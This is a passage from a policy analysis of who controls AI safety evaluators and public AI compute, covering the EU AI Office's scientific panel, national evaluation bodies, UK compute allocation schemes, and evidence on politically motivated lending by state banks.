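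Panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, and a simple majority, 31 of the 60, can issue it. The panel can therefore warn the AI Office without the Commission's agreement, but it cannot make the office act. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to take any measures, and it can delay that deadline by asking for more information. If it decides against measures, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to give reasons.

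The panel has less power to investigate. If a third of the members agree, the expert in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer. The office may refuse, but it must then give its reasons and report regularly to the AI Board, where national governments are represented. An alert about a model that the Commission would prefer not to examine might therefore have to rely on public evidence. Preparing the alert would also be unpaid, because the Commission pays experts only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

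The panel also has only partial control over publication. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run its secretariat, which must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but can leave out trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would disclose "strategic interests of the Union". That last exception is broad enough to cover much that is politically embarrassing. The list of documents to be published does not mention alerts, so it is unclear whether the public would learn of one that the AI Office had closed. Hearings may be a better way to inform the public, because their conclusions must be made public. If three members request it, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise a hearing with outsiders.

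There has been little sign of conflict so far. After a special meeting in October with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, the panel contributed to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions no alert. This is weak evidence either way, because the panel was less than six months old and the office was already pursuing the incidents that worried the panel.

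In August, according to Verdict, Oxford professor Alessandro Abate became the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, but the European Commission still listed him as a panel member in November. If he holds both positions, he helps write independent advice to an office he also advises from within.

### A research institute, a technology agency or a security secretariat?

South Korea, Japan and France seem to have placed their evaluators in three different kinds of organisation. There is little public evidence of how these organisations have treated unwelcome findings, so any assessment of their strengths and weaknesses has to rely mostly on what such organisations normally do.

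A public research institute, which Korea appears to have chosen, employs people whose careers depend on publishing. This raises V, the value of getting a report out, in the earlier condition for when a head publishes. Such an institute is also well suited to studying testing methods. Adan and colleagues record that, in an international exercise in July 2025, the Korean team tested how results changed with a model's size and with the setting that controls how random its answers are. But a research institute has less access to classified information and less influence over companies. It may also rely on grants from the ministry that would have directed it more openly had it been an internal unit.

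The Information-technology Promotion Agency hosts Japan's institute, which develops standards as well as evaluations. The agency's advantage is that it works with the industry that will have to use the tests. Its main weakness is that it sits under the ministry responsible for industry, which might not welcome a bad result for a Japanese product. The agency does put a layer of management between the testers and the minister, but NIST provided the same kind of layer for CAISI and did not prevent White House involvement.

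In 2024 France's AI Evaluation Center belonged to the national measurement laboratory and Inria, the national computer science institute. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, has since become involved and published a joint testing report on its website. A security agency can give evaluators access to secrets and to specialists in cyberattacks, and it has less reason than an economy ministry to protect a domestic company. But it can justify withholding almost any result. The joint report provides little evidence about this problem because its language tests used openly available models.

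The research institute looks the best protected of the three against quiet suppression if its funding lasts for several years, but it is probably the worst placed to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Resources without authority

Adan and colleagues show in their African study that an evaluator can be well supplied and still have little independence. They call this a "control gap" and argue that more resources on the same terms would not close it.

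One of their cases is a Spanish-led study of software that reads ultrasound scans of unborn babies. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and a team in Barcelona designed and ran the tests. The computing took one ordinary graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware does not explain why the African hospitals were left out of the analysis.

The same point applies to computing power in two other projects. Researchers at South African universities tested language software on their own machines and some paid cloud services, without outside funding, and Adan and colleagues rated their independence as high. The South African company Lelapa AI had eight high-end chips through free Microsoft credits. Adan and colleagues rated it only partly independent because Microsoft could withdraw the credits.

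Kenya's AI Safety Institute is the closest case to the bodies in the table. It has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record. In the July 2025 exercise, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and led the scoring and analysis. Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors, but they have no published right to repeat or continue the tests.

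This division of work may have affected quality. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, and in most risk categories they disagreed most on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya, which could best judge the Kiswahili answers, did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors.

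They conclude that participants given access to resources can remain dependent if they don't also get authority over priorities, methods and publication. Their evidence comes from documents, which may leave out some of what participants did. Canada, a rich country, also has no recorded model runs in the joint exercises, and both countries may have chosen their roles. Even so, the conclusion applies quite well to ministries. If a ministry doubles its institute's computing budget but still chooses the tests and approves the reports, the institute becomes more capable but no more independent.

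### Does joint testing make suppression harder?

The international network of AI safety institutes published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues had found no later one by October 2026. The record gives some reason for optimism. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but the others still completed and published it. The second tested a model from the French company Mistral. Singapore ran those tests in all ten languages, so a French official who disliked the results could not have kept them from Singapore. The second and third reports are also in a public archive of scientific papers, so no single government could now withdraw them.

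More institutes also produced their own results. Four of the ten participants ran models themselves in the second exercise, and six of the nine did in the third, including the EU AI Office, which ran cyber tests that others had designed. An institute that only receives another's results would find it harder to notice that something was missing.

Whether this prevents suppression depends on who may publish. Suppose three institutes hold the same adverse result, and each government has an independent 20% chance of wanting to suppress it. If each institute can publish alone, the result stays hidden only when all three governments object, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. If publication needs everyone's consent, the probability of suppression is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, compared with 20% for one institute working alone. Allied governments will often object to the same findings, so separate publication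 probably helps less than this calculation suggests.

Adan and colleagues recommend that participants have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish separately. The last of these matters most here. A separate report might depend on the tests, and Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun or reuse them.

Joint testing has also not yet been shown to work when a government wants to block it. The models known to have been used in the first exercise and in the language tests of the second were openly available, so no government could have kept them from the testers. If a model is unreleased, a government can intervene before testing by asking the developer not to share it, as Washington did in AISI's case. An agreement among institutes to publish whatever they find would not help if only one of them had been allowed to see the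 model.

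## Who decides who gets publicly funded compute?

In Britain, ministers choose which machines to build and which research gets priority, and ministry officials share the final decision on large awards. Researchers outside government rank most of the big scientific proposals, while a government investment fund picks the startups. Elsewhere, some ministries hand out subsidies directly, and some universities form consortia whose members share a machine.

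A minister can influence whether and where to build a machine, how much of it to reserve for the government's priorities, and which applicant gets time on it. Decisions about building and reserving are normally general direction, while choosing an applicant is case direction.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak's government chose the University of Edinburgh to host a new national supercomputer, at a cost of about £800 million. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 shelved it within a month, together with £500 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the group of publicly funded AI supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI. Labour said that its predecessor had never set the money aside. In June 2025 the Labour government revived the Edinburgh project. In its Compute Roadmap the following month, it committed up to £750 million to the machine and planned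 to have it running in 2027.

There is little sign of favouritism here, since Conservative and Labour ministers chose the same site and Edinburgh already ran ARCHER2, the national supercomputer that the new machine will replace. Ministers also acted openly, and a new government is entitled to review its predecessor's spending. But within two years researchers across many fields had gained, lost and regained a machine that takes years to plan, and no reviewer had assessed any proposal to use it. An independent panel for allocating computer time would not have protected them, because without the machine it would have had no time to allocate.

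The government has since promised much more. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the government was investing up to £2 billion in public compute until 2030, including the Edinburgh machine and a twentyfold expansion of the AIRR (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). A later government could reverse these plans as quickly as Labour reversed Sunak's.

### How much is reserved?

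The roadmap also changed how the government divides time on its machines. It criticised the old system as slow and fragmented, and said officials had cared more about keeping the machines busy than about results. Under the new principles, which include "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality", anyone may apply but the government will concentrate time on fewer projects.

AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, are the two government bodies that receive reserved capacity. Each decides how to use its own share. The trade body techUK welcomed the roadmap but said the new allocation model needed more detail. The sizes of the two shares are among the missing details, and the available figures allow only a rough estimate of the share for startups.

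Compute is usually measured in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one graphics chip running for one hour. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to DSIT's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025). Running all of them for the 8,760 hours in a year would supply at most 47.7 million GPU hours. In 2026 the main open call for research projects offered 8 million, or about 17% of that. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued startups' access to the AIRR at around £20 million a year. In June the fund doubled the compute available to startups.

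If that raised the value to £40 million, and a GPU hour is worth £2, startups would receive 20 million hours, or 42% of Isambard-AI's maximum. At £4 an hour, they would receive 21%. Both prices are assumptions, and some of the time may come from the AIRR's machines in Cambridge. Even so, the government may well be giving more time to companies that its own fund selects than to everyone who competes in the main open call.

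High demand makes these shares valuable. In three months the fund received more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Meeting them all would have occupied all of Isambard-AI for almost 17 months. Some applicants probably asked for more than they needed because the time was free, but whoever chooses among them still has a lot of valuable compute to allocate.

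### From application to award on Isambard-AI

The size of an award depends heavily on the application route. The table combines the limits in Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* with those for the two reserved tracks. The last column converts each limit into the equivalent number of chips running continuously.

| Route | Who can use it | Largest award | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other organisations | 10,000 GPU hours over 3 months | 5 chips |
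| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 GPU hours over 3 months | 9 chips |
| AI Open Access | Anyone working in the government's priority areas | 1.4 million GPU hours over 12 months | 160 chips |
| Sovereign AI | Startups that the fund selects | 1 million GPU hours | 114 chips, if used over a year |
| AISI | AISI | Unknown | Unknown |

The AI Open Access route is the best documented. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, required projects to fit one of six areas from the government's AI for Science strategy: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. The call had 8 million hours available, enough for 160 projects of the smallest permitted size but fewer than six of the largest.

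UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the arm's-length research funder, first checks that applications are eligible. It then uses "distributed peer review", in which the applicants assess one another. Each applicant reviews up to five proposals from a pool other than their own, so marking a proposal down cannot improve the reviewer's own ranking. Applicants who don't deliver their reviews on time have their own applications removed from consideration. UKRI had tried this method before on a smaller call for innovators.

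The reviewers' scores place each application in one of three tiers. Applications in the top tier get compute time first, with a partial lottery if there is not enough for all of them. Any remaining time goes by lottery to applications in the middle tier. A team from UKRI and the new business department, BIST, makes the final decision.

This process protects against favouritism in several ways. UKRI does not have to appoint a panel, so nobody can fill one with sympathetic members, and lobbying cannot change the result of a lottery. But the guidance does not specify when the final team may depart from the ranking, and it reserves the right to change the assessment process. UKRI and BIST may also pause a project to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", though they promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. The power to pause projects could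 be very useful in a pandemic, but the guidance does not define a high-priority project or say which official can declare one.

Outsiders could check the lottery if they knew which applications were in each tier and which ones won. Suppose 20 applications of equal size are in the middle tier and ten of them win. In a fair lottery, five particular companies with ties to a minister would all win only about 1.6% of the time, so that result would be a reason to investigate. The guidance includes no commitment to publish the tiers, the scores or even the winners, and it is unclear whether any auditor or researcher has examined who received time on the AIRR.

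The UK government has also used more conventional review. For its November 2025 call, *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), it appointed independent panellists to judge projects in priority areas of science. An independent panel of AI researchers was also to judge the Sovereign AI Unit's first call, in the summer of 2025, which *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* described as a pilot. Appointed experts can compare a bold proposal with the whole field, which is difficult for an applicant who sees only five proposals. But whoever appoints the panel has some influence over which proposals it favours.

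### The Sovereign AI fund

A startup seeking a large allocation can apply through the fund instead, but it cannot have the same proposal considered by both routes. The fund judges applicants on their strategic relevance to Britain, technical quality, growth potential and need for compute. In April 2026 it announced its first six recipients: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Their work ranges from models of brain disease to coding tools for the defence industry.

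The UK government's announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, named the winners and described their work, but did not give each company's compute hours or scores, or identify the unsuccessful applicants. There may be good commercial reasons not to name rejected startups, but the fund could still publish the winners' hours and an anonymous list of scores.

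The fund also agreed a right of first refusal on future investments with several of the recipients. It can therefore give a company public compute and later buy shares in it based on the results. The government argues that this lets the public share in the value that the compute creates. The arrangement also gives the fund a reason to favour companies that will make good investments over those whose research would be more useful to the public but less profitable. A company developing a tool to find faults in other companies' models might well be in the second group.

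Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* also lists up to £100 million for government contracts, money for datasets and help with visa costs. Applicants can seek compute and other support in a single submission. This is convenient for a small company, but it also means that a founder who falls out with the fund could lose access to a supercomputer, investment and government contracts at once.

In *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written ministerial answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) explained that ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk. Ministers do not formally choose the companies; an investment committee, chaired by the managing partner, makes individual investment and funding decisions up to a set limit. The committee reports monthly to the board of British Technology Investments, a government-owned company, and to a strategy board that oversees the whole programme. The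 company's board may decide exceptional cases, according to another ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*. Neither answer explains what makes a case exceptional, and the second is about equity, so it may not describe how the fund awards compute.

This division between general and case direction is reasonable, but it depends on the people who run the fund. Narayan was asked whether personal or political connections, including links to former senior political figures, could influence the choice of the fund's leader. He replied that Suzanne Ashman had won the post of managing partner in a five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates, and that ministers had no part in it. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), also a government account, adds that outside experts took part in the interviews.

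Ashman withdraws from decisions that conflict with her interests, under terms she agreed with the department's most senior official. The fund's statement does not list those interests, so outsiders cannot tell when she should withdraw. The fund's chair, James Wise, is still a partner at Balderton, a venture capital firm, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding*. Experienced investors are probably better than civil servants at judging startups, but they are also more likely to know the founders and to have money in competing companies.

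### Schemes in other countries

Most of the schemes outside Britain are recent, and the following descriptions concern their original design, which governments may since have changed.

The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 with other federal agencies and some two dozen companies and non-profits, which contributed computing time, models and data. The foundation and the Department of Energy chose the projects. Their early priorities included research on safe and trustworthy AI, which had its own category. In May 2024 they published a list of the first 35 projects, disclosing more about their selections than the British guidance requires.

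A pilot can end when an agency changes its budget. The CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would establish the resource in law. As introduced, it would put the National Science Foundation in charge, and an outside organisation would run the resource day to day. A committee of federal agencies, under the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, would steer it. The law would make the resource harder to abolish, but it would also give the White House a formal role in directing it. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, is one of the two officials CAISI's senior staff were reportedly going to answer to.

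In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating countries. The EU and the host countries divide the computing time roughly in proportion to what they paid, and outside experts review the larger scientific proposals. Its "AI factories" are centres built around these machines that also give startups technical help. No single minister controls the system, though each host government distributes its own share, and the EU can reserve time for projects it considers strategic. The planned "gigafactories" would be much larger and would rely mainly on private money. Their investors will want to sell most of the computing time, so the contracts that fix the public share may affect public access more than the rules for reviewing applications.

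India has relied on private data centres. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the electronics and information technology ministry pays up to 40% of the price of time on approved suppliers' chips. It has also chosen companies to build Indian language models, beginning in April 2025 with Sarvam AI, which was to receive 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips for six months. Used continuously, those chips would provide almost 18 million GPU hours, about 18 times the maximum for a British startup from the Sovereign AI fund. An award of this size makes the choice of company a matter of industrial policy, and a minister is unlikely to leave that choice entirely to reviewers.

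The two American state schemes are less closely tied to a ministry. New York's Empire AI is a consortium of universities and research institutes that share a machine at the University at Buffalo. The state promised most of the initial money, so the governor and legislature have influence through later budgets, but the users are researchers at the member institutions. In California, a 2025 state law set up a consortium to design CalCompute. The executive and the legislature both appoint members, who include academics and representatives of labour and consumer groups. The work depends on the legislature providing money, so CalCompute could go unbuilt even if its governance is well balanced.

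### Should ministers steer?

Part of the case for steering is that when the public pays for a scarce machine, elected politicians have a good claim to set research priorities. A panel of scientists can say which of two fusion projects is better, but it has no special authority to decide whether the country needs fusion research more than medical research. Politicians can also concentrate computing time on a few projects large enough to need a supercomputer, whereas a committee might give everyone a little.

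Speed is another advantage. At the fund's launch, Wise described hearing about a company's fundraising round one week, meeting its founders the following Monday, checking the company on Tuesday and deciding to invest on Wednesday (Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026)). Applicants to the AI Open Access call had to wait at least five weeks after the deadline to start. A new model can be out of date within months, so a startup may miss its chance during a long review. But Wise was describing an investment that other investors were also considering. A two-day decision also leaves little time to look for conflicts of interest or record reasons that an auditor could examine later.

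Steering by a ministry can also improve accountability, because Parliament can question a minister about the fund but can't easily question dozens of applicants who have reviewed one another's work. Reviewers have interests too. They may prefer familiar methods, and those in the same small field may give generous reviews in the hope of receiving them later.

These arguments make a much stronger case for letting ministers set priorities than for letting them choose who gets compute. A minister can prefer fusion to medicine without knowing who has applied. The need for speed justifies using small expert panels and standing review teams as much as it justifies using officials. A minister can also answer to Parliament for the whole scheme without choosing the recipients.

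The danger of steering is greatest where the criteria are vague. It is fairly clear whether a project concerns fusion, but almost any AI company can claim strategic relevance to Britain. If the fund chose a weak company that a minister liked, outsiders would struggle to prove that the fund had departed from its purpose. Companies also have much to gain, because free supercomputer time is worth money to them, much like a cheap loan from a state bank.

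British subsidy rules partly limit this temptation. On the AI Open Access route, compute can make up at most 70% of a small company's costs for industrial research, and 45% for experimental development, which is closer to the market. A company that received £700,000 worth of compute for industrial research would have to put at least £300,000 of its own into the project. This discourages companies from applying for compute they don't need, but it doesn't stop officials from choosing a friendly company that can afford its share.

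No evidence has emerged that a British minister chose a particular recipient, but the available records would make such evidence hard to find. Ministers also have an interest in the result. For example, the technology secretary announced the first awards at an event with the press and the founders present.

### Safety research and the evaluators' own machines

The amount of public compute that goes to safety research is unknown, even in Britain. Safety is not one of the six priority areas for AI Open Access. A university team studying how to detect deception in AI models might qualify under "AI for scientific discovery", which includes new algorithms and software, but it would compete against projects that fit the call much better. Otherwise it could use the Gateway route, where the largest award equals five chips for three months. That is enough for many experiments on small models but far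 too little to train a large one.

The Sovereign AI fund lists "trust and assurance" among its focus areas, and it is seeking ways to manage the risks of AI agents through one of its procurement challenges. However, none of its first six compute recipients works mainly on safety, judging by the government's descriptions. Doubleword comes closest, since its products include tools for governing and auditing models.

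Most of the public compute for safety may therefore go to AISI. This would give outside researchers little chance to check the institute's work or to study risks it has chosen not to work on. If the priority areas discouraged researchers from proposing an independent safety project, ministers would not have to suppress it.

AISI is more secure than an ordinary applicant because it allocates its own capacity, so no official has to approve the computing for a particular test. The roadmap justified this partly by AISI's need to "operate independently, flexibly, and at scale". But ministers still decide how much capacity AISI gets. In the terms Adan and colleagues used for their African cases, AISI has design authority but only part of the infrastructure authority.

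AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, and BIST took over DSIT's role in the AIRR, at least for open access awards. Control over AISI's budget and computing time is therefore split between two departments, and in principle neither can cut both. But Narayan holds posts in both departments, and the prime minister can overrule either.

This dependence matters more for some models than for others. Developers usually run their unreleased models on their own computers and let AISI test them remotely, so AISI relies on the company for access and needs its own machines mainly for supporting work. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, AISI can run the model without the company's help but needs more chips to do so. Public compute therefore makes evaluators somewhat less dependent on industry but more dependent on the government.

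### Chip makers and cloud companies

Industry still has influence over publicly owned compute. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists five technology companies (AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia) as partners in the AIRR, alongside the government, UKRI and two universities. Isambard-AI depends on Nvidia's chips, and researchers who have written software for them would need time and money to switch to another maker's. Nvidia has no obvious way to stop a test on a machine it has already sold, but it would have influence when the government wants spare parts, upgrades or early access to the next generation of chips.

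A cloud company has more immediate power because it owns the machine and can change its prices, withdraw credits or refuse a customer. The UK government plans to add cloud computing to the AIRR and is looking for private partners to build and run new supercomputers, which should make the service larger and more flexible. But the biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models or have invested in companies that do. An evaluator who rented from one of them might be testing a model that the company had built or invested in. The US pilot had a similar problem, because some of the companies that contributed resources also made models that safety researchers would want to study.

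Governments have begun to respond by favouring domestic suppliers. In November 2026 Canada added C$700 million to its AI Compute Access Fund, bringing it to C$1 billion, and said it would pay more when companies used computing owned and run in Canada (Stan, 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*). The policy lets Canadian companies still choose their supplier and makes them less exposed to decisions in Washington. It also gives the ministry a say in which cloud companies prosper, since someone has to decide which ones count as Canadian. A domestic supplier that relies on such a subsidy may be even less willing than a foreign one to offend the government that pays it.

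## Do state banks lend for political reasons?

Many state banks do, especially just before elections. Researchers have found state banks in Italy, Pakistan, India, Brazil, Turkey and Germany giving more credit, or cheaper credit, where it was likely to help politicians. The cost to a country is much less certain, and some state lending has created jobs or kept credit available when private banks cut back.

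Political lending is lending based on electoral or partisan advantage instead of economic merit. The scope for it is large, since the world has more than 900 public banks with nearly $49 trillion in assets, according to an estimate that Akin and Ozsoy (2023) cite. Banks are unusually easy to study because they record each loan's borrower, size, terms and repayment, and because researchers can compare public banks with private ones, which often lend to the same kinds of customer.

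### State ownership and slow growth

The best-known study, *Government Ownership of Banks* (La Porta, Lopez-De-Silanes and Shleifer, 2002), compared state ownership of banks across countries around the world. Countries where the state owned more of the banking system in 1970 later had slower growth in income per head, mainly because their productivity grew more slowly. A state share ten percentage points lower was associated with an estimated 0.23 percentage points more growth a year, which would make a country about 6% richer after 25 years. La Porta and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported the view that politicians use state banks for their own ends, and contradicted the optimistic view of the 1960s that state banks would finance development.

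This comparison cannot establish what caused the slow growth. La Porta and colleagues also found that state ownership was higher in poor countries with interventionist governments and weak property rights, and any of these conditions could slow growth regardless of who owned the banks. Ownership was measured in 1970, before the growth in question, but a government may have taken over the banks because private finance was already failing, and its economy might have done badly under any owner. Even if state banks did slow growth, they could have done so through incompetent management rather than political favours.

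The correlation also varies a lot between countries. Körner and Schnabel (2010), in *Public Ownership of Banks and Economic Growth*, found that state ownership harmed growth only where the financial system was undeveloped and political institutions were poor. In highly developed countries they found no effect or even a positive one. Researchers had to look at individual loans to find out whether politics affects lending.

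### Comparing state and private lenders

Sapienza (2003) compared loan contracts in Italy and found that state-owned banks charged lower interest than private banks to similar or identical firms. Cole (2009), in *Fixing Market Failures or Fixing Elections?*, puts the difference at about half a percentage point.

A discount is not necessarily political. The state banks in Sapienza's study mostly favoured large firms and firms in depressed areas, and a government might have good reasons to help a depressed area. Better evidence of political lending is that the discount grew with the local strength of the party affiliated with the bank. It is hard to see why that party's popularity would entitle a firm to cheaper credit. But we would need repayment records, not just interest rates, to tell whether the loans were bad.

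Khwaja and Mian (2005), in *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?*, used the Pakistani central bank's data on every corporate loan in the country between 1996 and 2002, covering more than 90,000 firms. To find politically connected firms, they compared the full names of company directors with those of candidates in the 1993 and 1997 elections. By this definition, 23% of firms had a politician on the board, and these firms received 37% of all lending.

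Matching names misses a politician's brother and may catch a stranger who shares a politician's name. These errors make the two groups of firms look more alike than they are, so Khwaja and Mian probably underestimated the favouritism.

The table gives the share of lending in default, before any adjustment for differences between firms.

| | Firms without a politician | Firms with a politician | Difference |
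|---|---|---|---|
| State banks | 19.9% | 30.8% | 10.9 points |
| Private banks | About 6% | About 6% | None |

Private banks did not lose more money on firms with politicians on their boards than on other firms, as they should have if those firms were simply riskier businesses. The first row alone could not rule out that explanation. State banks did badly with ordinary firms too, but much worse with politicians' firms, so general incompetence cannot explain the pattern either. After Khwaja and Mian allowed for differences in size, industry, location and other characteristics, the extra default at state banks was still 9.9 points.

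State and private banks might still have lent to different kinds of connected firms. Khwaja and Mian therefore compared each firm's state loans with its own private loans, using the 5,440 firms that borrowed from both. This controls for anything about a firm that affects all its lenders equally, such as a strong need for credit. Having a politician on the board raised a firm's borrowing from state banks by about 29% relative to its borrowing from private ones.

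The difference in default fell to a statistically insignificant 1.4 points in this comparison. This makes sense, because a firm can rarely default on one bank while repaying another of equal standing. The state banks' heavy losses came largely from customers that had no private lender. Firms that borrowed only from state banks had an average default rate of 25.7%, compared with 5.4% for those that borrowed only from private banks. The difference in loan size is therefore clearer evidence of favouritism than the default record, which mainly shows the result of lending to bad borrowers.

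Khwaja and Mian also followed the same firms over time. When a firm's politician won an election, its private borrowing fell by about 11% and its state borrowing rose by about 20% relative to that, a net rise in state borrowing of roughly 7%. Much of the change was a switch from private to state credit. Firms also benefited when their politician was out of office. Politicians in Pakistan often changed parties and could expect to return to power soon, and a third of the connected firms had more than one politician on the board.

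Khwaja and Mian found favouritism towards politicians' firms only at the state banks that were supposed to operate commercially. They found none at state banks with an explicit social purpose, such as those for farmers, women or small businesses. This is evidence against the explanation that politicians' firms took on useful but risky projects that private lenders avoided, since the favouritism should then have been strongest at the social banks. Yet the social banks had a much higher default rate overall, 41.7% against 23.1%. A high default rate is therefore poor evidence of political lending unless researchers can compare different kinds of borrower at the same bank.

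The study covers only firms that received a loan, so it cannot show how many ordinary firms the state banks turned away. Khwaja and Mian acknowledge that their estimate of the cost to Pakistan, between 0.3% and 1.9% of GDP a year, is speculative. The lower figure counts only the economic harm from the taxes that pay for the extra defaults. The higher figure also assumes that the defaulted money earned no net return. Their data on textile exporters lend this assumption some support, since they suggest that state banks lent to weak firms.

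### Lending before elections

Researchers can also detect political influence by comparing lending at different points in the election cycle, because a farmer's need for a loan does not depend on when the next election is due. Cole used this method to study farm lending in 412 Indian districts between 1992 and 1999. Indian states vote in different years, so a national boom or a change in interest rates cannot explain a rise in lending that follows each state's election calendar.

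One difficulty is that state governments can fall early, or can call early elections, perhaps because the local economy is doing well, and lending may be high then anyway. About a quarter of the elections in Cole's data came early. He therefore relied on when each election was due under the constitution's five-year rule, which politicians could not adjust to suit the economy.

State banks' farm lending was about 6% higher in scheduled election years than in other years, and about 8% higher than at its lowest point, two years before the election. These increases are large compared with the average annual growth in such lending, which was only 0.5% after inflation. Other lending showed no clear cycle.

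The extra money also went disproportionately to marginal districts. In election years, a district that the ruling party had won or lost by 15 percentage points received 5% to 6% less farm credit than one where the result had been very close. In other years the margin made no difference. Even if farmers needed more credit every five years for some reason unrelated to politics, that would not explain why marginal districts received the most.

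Cole finds no such cycle among private banks, but they are a weaker comparison group in India than in Pakistan. They supplied only about a tenth of all credit, did little farm lending and were absent from many districts. His estimates for them are too imprecise to rule out a cycle. His case depends much more on comparing marginal districts with safe ones, and election years with other years.

Cole found in repayment records that the volume of farm loans at least six months overdue was about 16% higher at state banks in election years than two years earlier, twice the increase in lending. After the election, the overdue volume fell sharply where the winning party had done well, by about 27% in districts that party had carried by 15 points. Cole thinks politicians persuaded banks to write off their supporters' loans. In 1987, the winning candidate for chief minister of Haryana campaigned on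 a promise to write off farm loans under 20,000 rupees, and he kept it.

Politicians seem to have used new loans to attract voters in close districts and write-offs to reward supporters in safe ones. A fall in bad debts can therefore reflect political favours, and anyone who looked only at the default rate in the year after an election might have thought that the banks were improving.

Cole found no sign that the extra credit increased farm output. However, he had usable output data for only 106 districts, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain. His lending data also cover only eight years, less than two full election cycles.

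Lending for political reasons may also have harmed other borrowers. Kumar found in *Risk Sharing Through Debt* that when Indian banks lent more to farmers before state elections, they lent less to manufacturers, who then cut production. Kumar also suggests that the farm lending contributed to the excessive debts that led to an expensive government bailout of farmers in 2008.

### Do other countries show the same pattern?

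Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, compared state and private banks across emerging markets and found that state banks increased their lending in election years relative to private banks. According to Cole's account of the study, this was because private banks' lending slowed in those years while state banks' lending grew at its usual rate.

A government might well want its banks to hide a slowdown from voters. But private banks may also become cautious when they do not know who will win an election, and a state bank that keeps lending then is doing what its supporters want. Dinç's comparison covers many countries, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to one of them, but it does not distinguish between these two explanations as well as Cole's evidence from marginal districts does.

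Germany is a harder test because it is rich and has strong institutions. *Electoral cycles in savings bank lending* (Englmaier and Stowasser, 2017) studies German savings banks between 1987 and 2009. By law, local politicians help manage these banks. Cooperative banks do very similar business without politicians' involvement, so they are a much better comparison group than India's private banks. German counties also vote at different times in different states.

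Englmaier and Stowasser found that savings banks adjusted their lending around local elections. The extra loans reduced the banks' profits, and defaults rose about three years after an election. An earlier version of the study, *Electoral Cycles in Savings Bank Lending* (2013), found a larger effect where the governing party was well entrenched and where the coming election was closely contested. The comparison with cooperative banks is imperfect, because if savings banks win customers from them before an election, the gap between the two will exaggerate the growth in total lending.

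The average savings bank made €7.6 million more in commercial loans in the year of a local election, according to a separate study, IWH's *Electoral Credit Supply Cycles Among German Savings Banks* (2015). Across all savings banks this came to €3.4 billion, or 0.4% of Germany's total credit supply over a complete electoral cycle. In election years, the savings banks' lending grew about 40% faster than in other years, but growth was normally low, so the rise was only 0.7 percentage points. *Electoral Cycles in Bank Lending Explained*, which covers 294 savings banks from 2006 to 2016, connects the cycle to the politicians who chair these banks and sit on their boards.

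Before local elections in Turkey, state banks lent relatively more in provinces controlled by the government's allies and less in opposition provinces, according to research described by LSE. Both changes peaked in the quarter of the election or the one before it, and faded quickly afterwards. Economic Research Forum's *Elections and economic cycles* (2020) reports that local government budgets had shown no such cycle since the early 2000s. An audit of the budgets alone would therefore have missed the change in lending.

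State loans can also affect what private firms do. Carvalho (2013), in *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks*, followed the manufacturing plants of Brazilian firms. Firms eligible for state loans hired more people in politically attractive regions just before competitive elections, and borrowed more from state banks on favourable terms. Their employment in other regions then grew more slowly. Politicians therefore seem to have moved at least some of these jobs to places where they needed votes, instead of creating new ones.

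Carvalho's evidence shows that the loans had some benefit, since the new jobs lasted beyond the election. It also shows how hard the harm is to see. Voters in the favoured region see a factory hiring, but people elsewhere are unlikely to connect a job that never appeared with a bank loan.

### The case for state lending

Supporters of state banks argue that private lenders neglect some worthwhile projects and withdraw credit when an economy most needs it. Brazil's state banks, for example, expanded their lending after the 2008 financial crisis, when private banks became cautious. State banks can do this because the government will accept losses that private shareholders would not.

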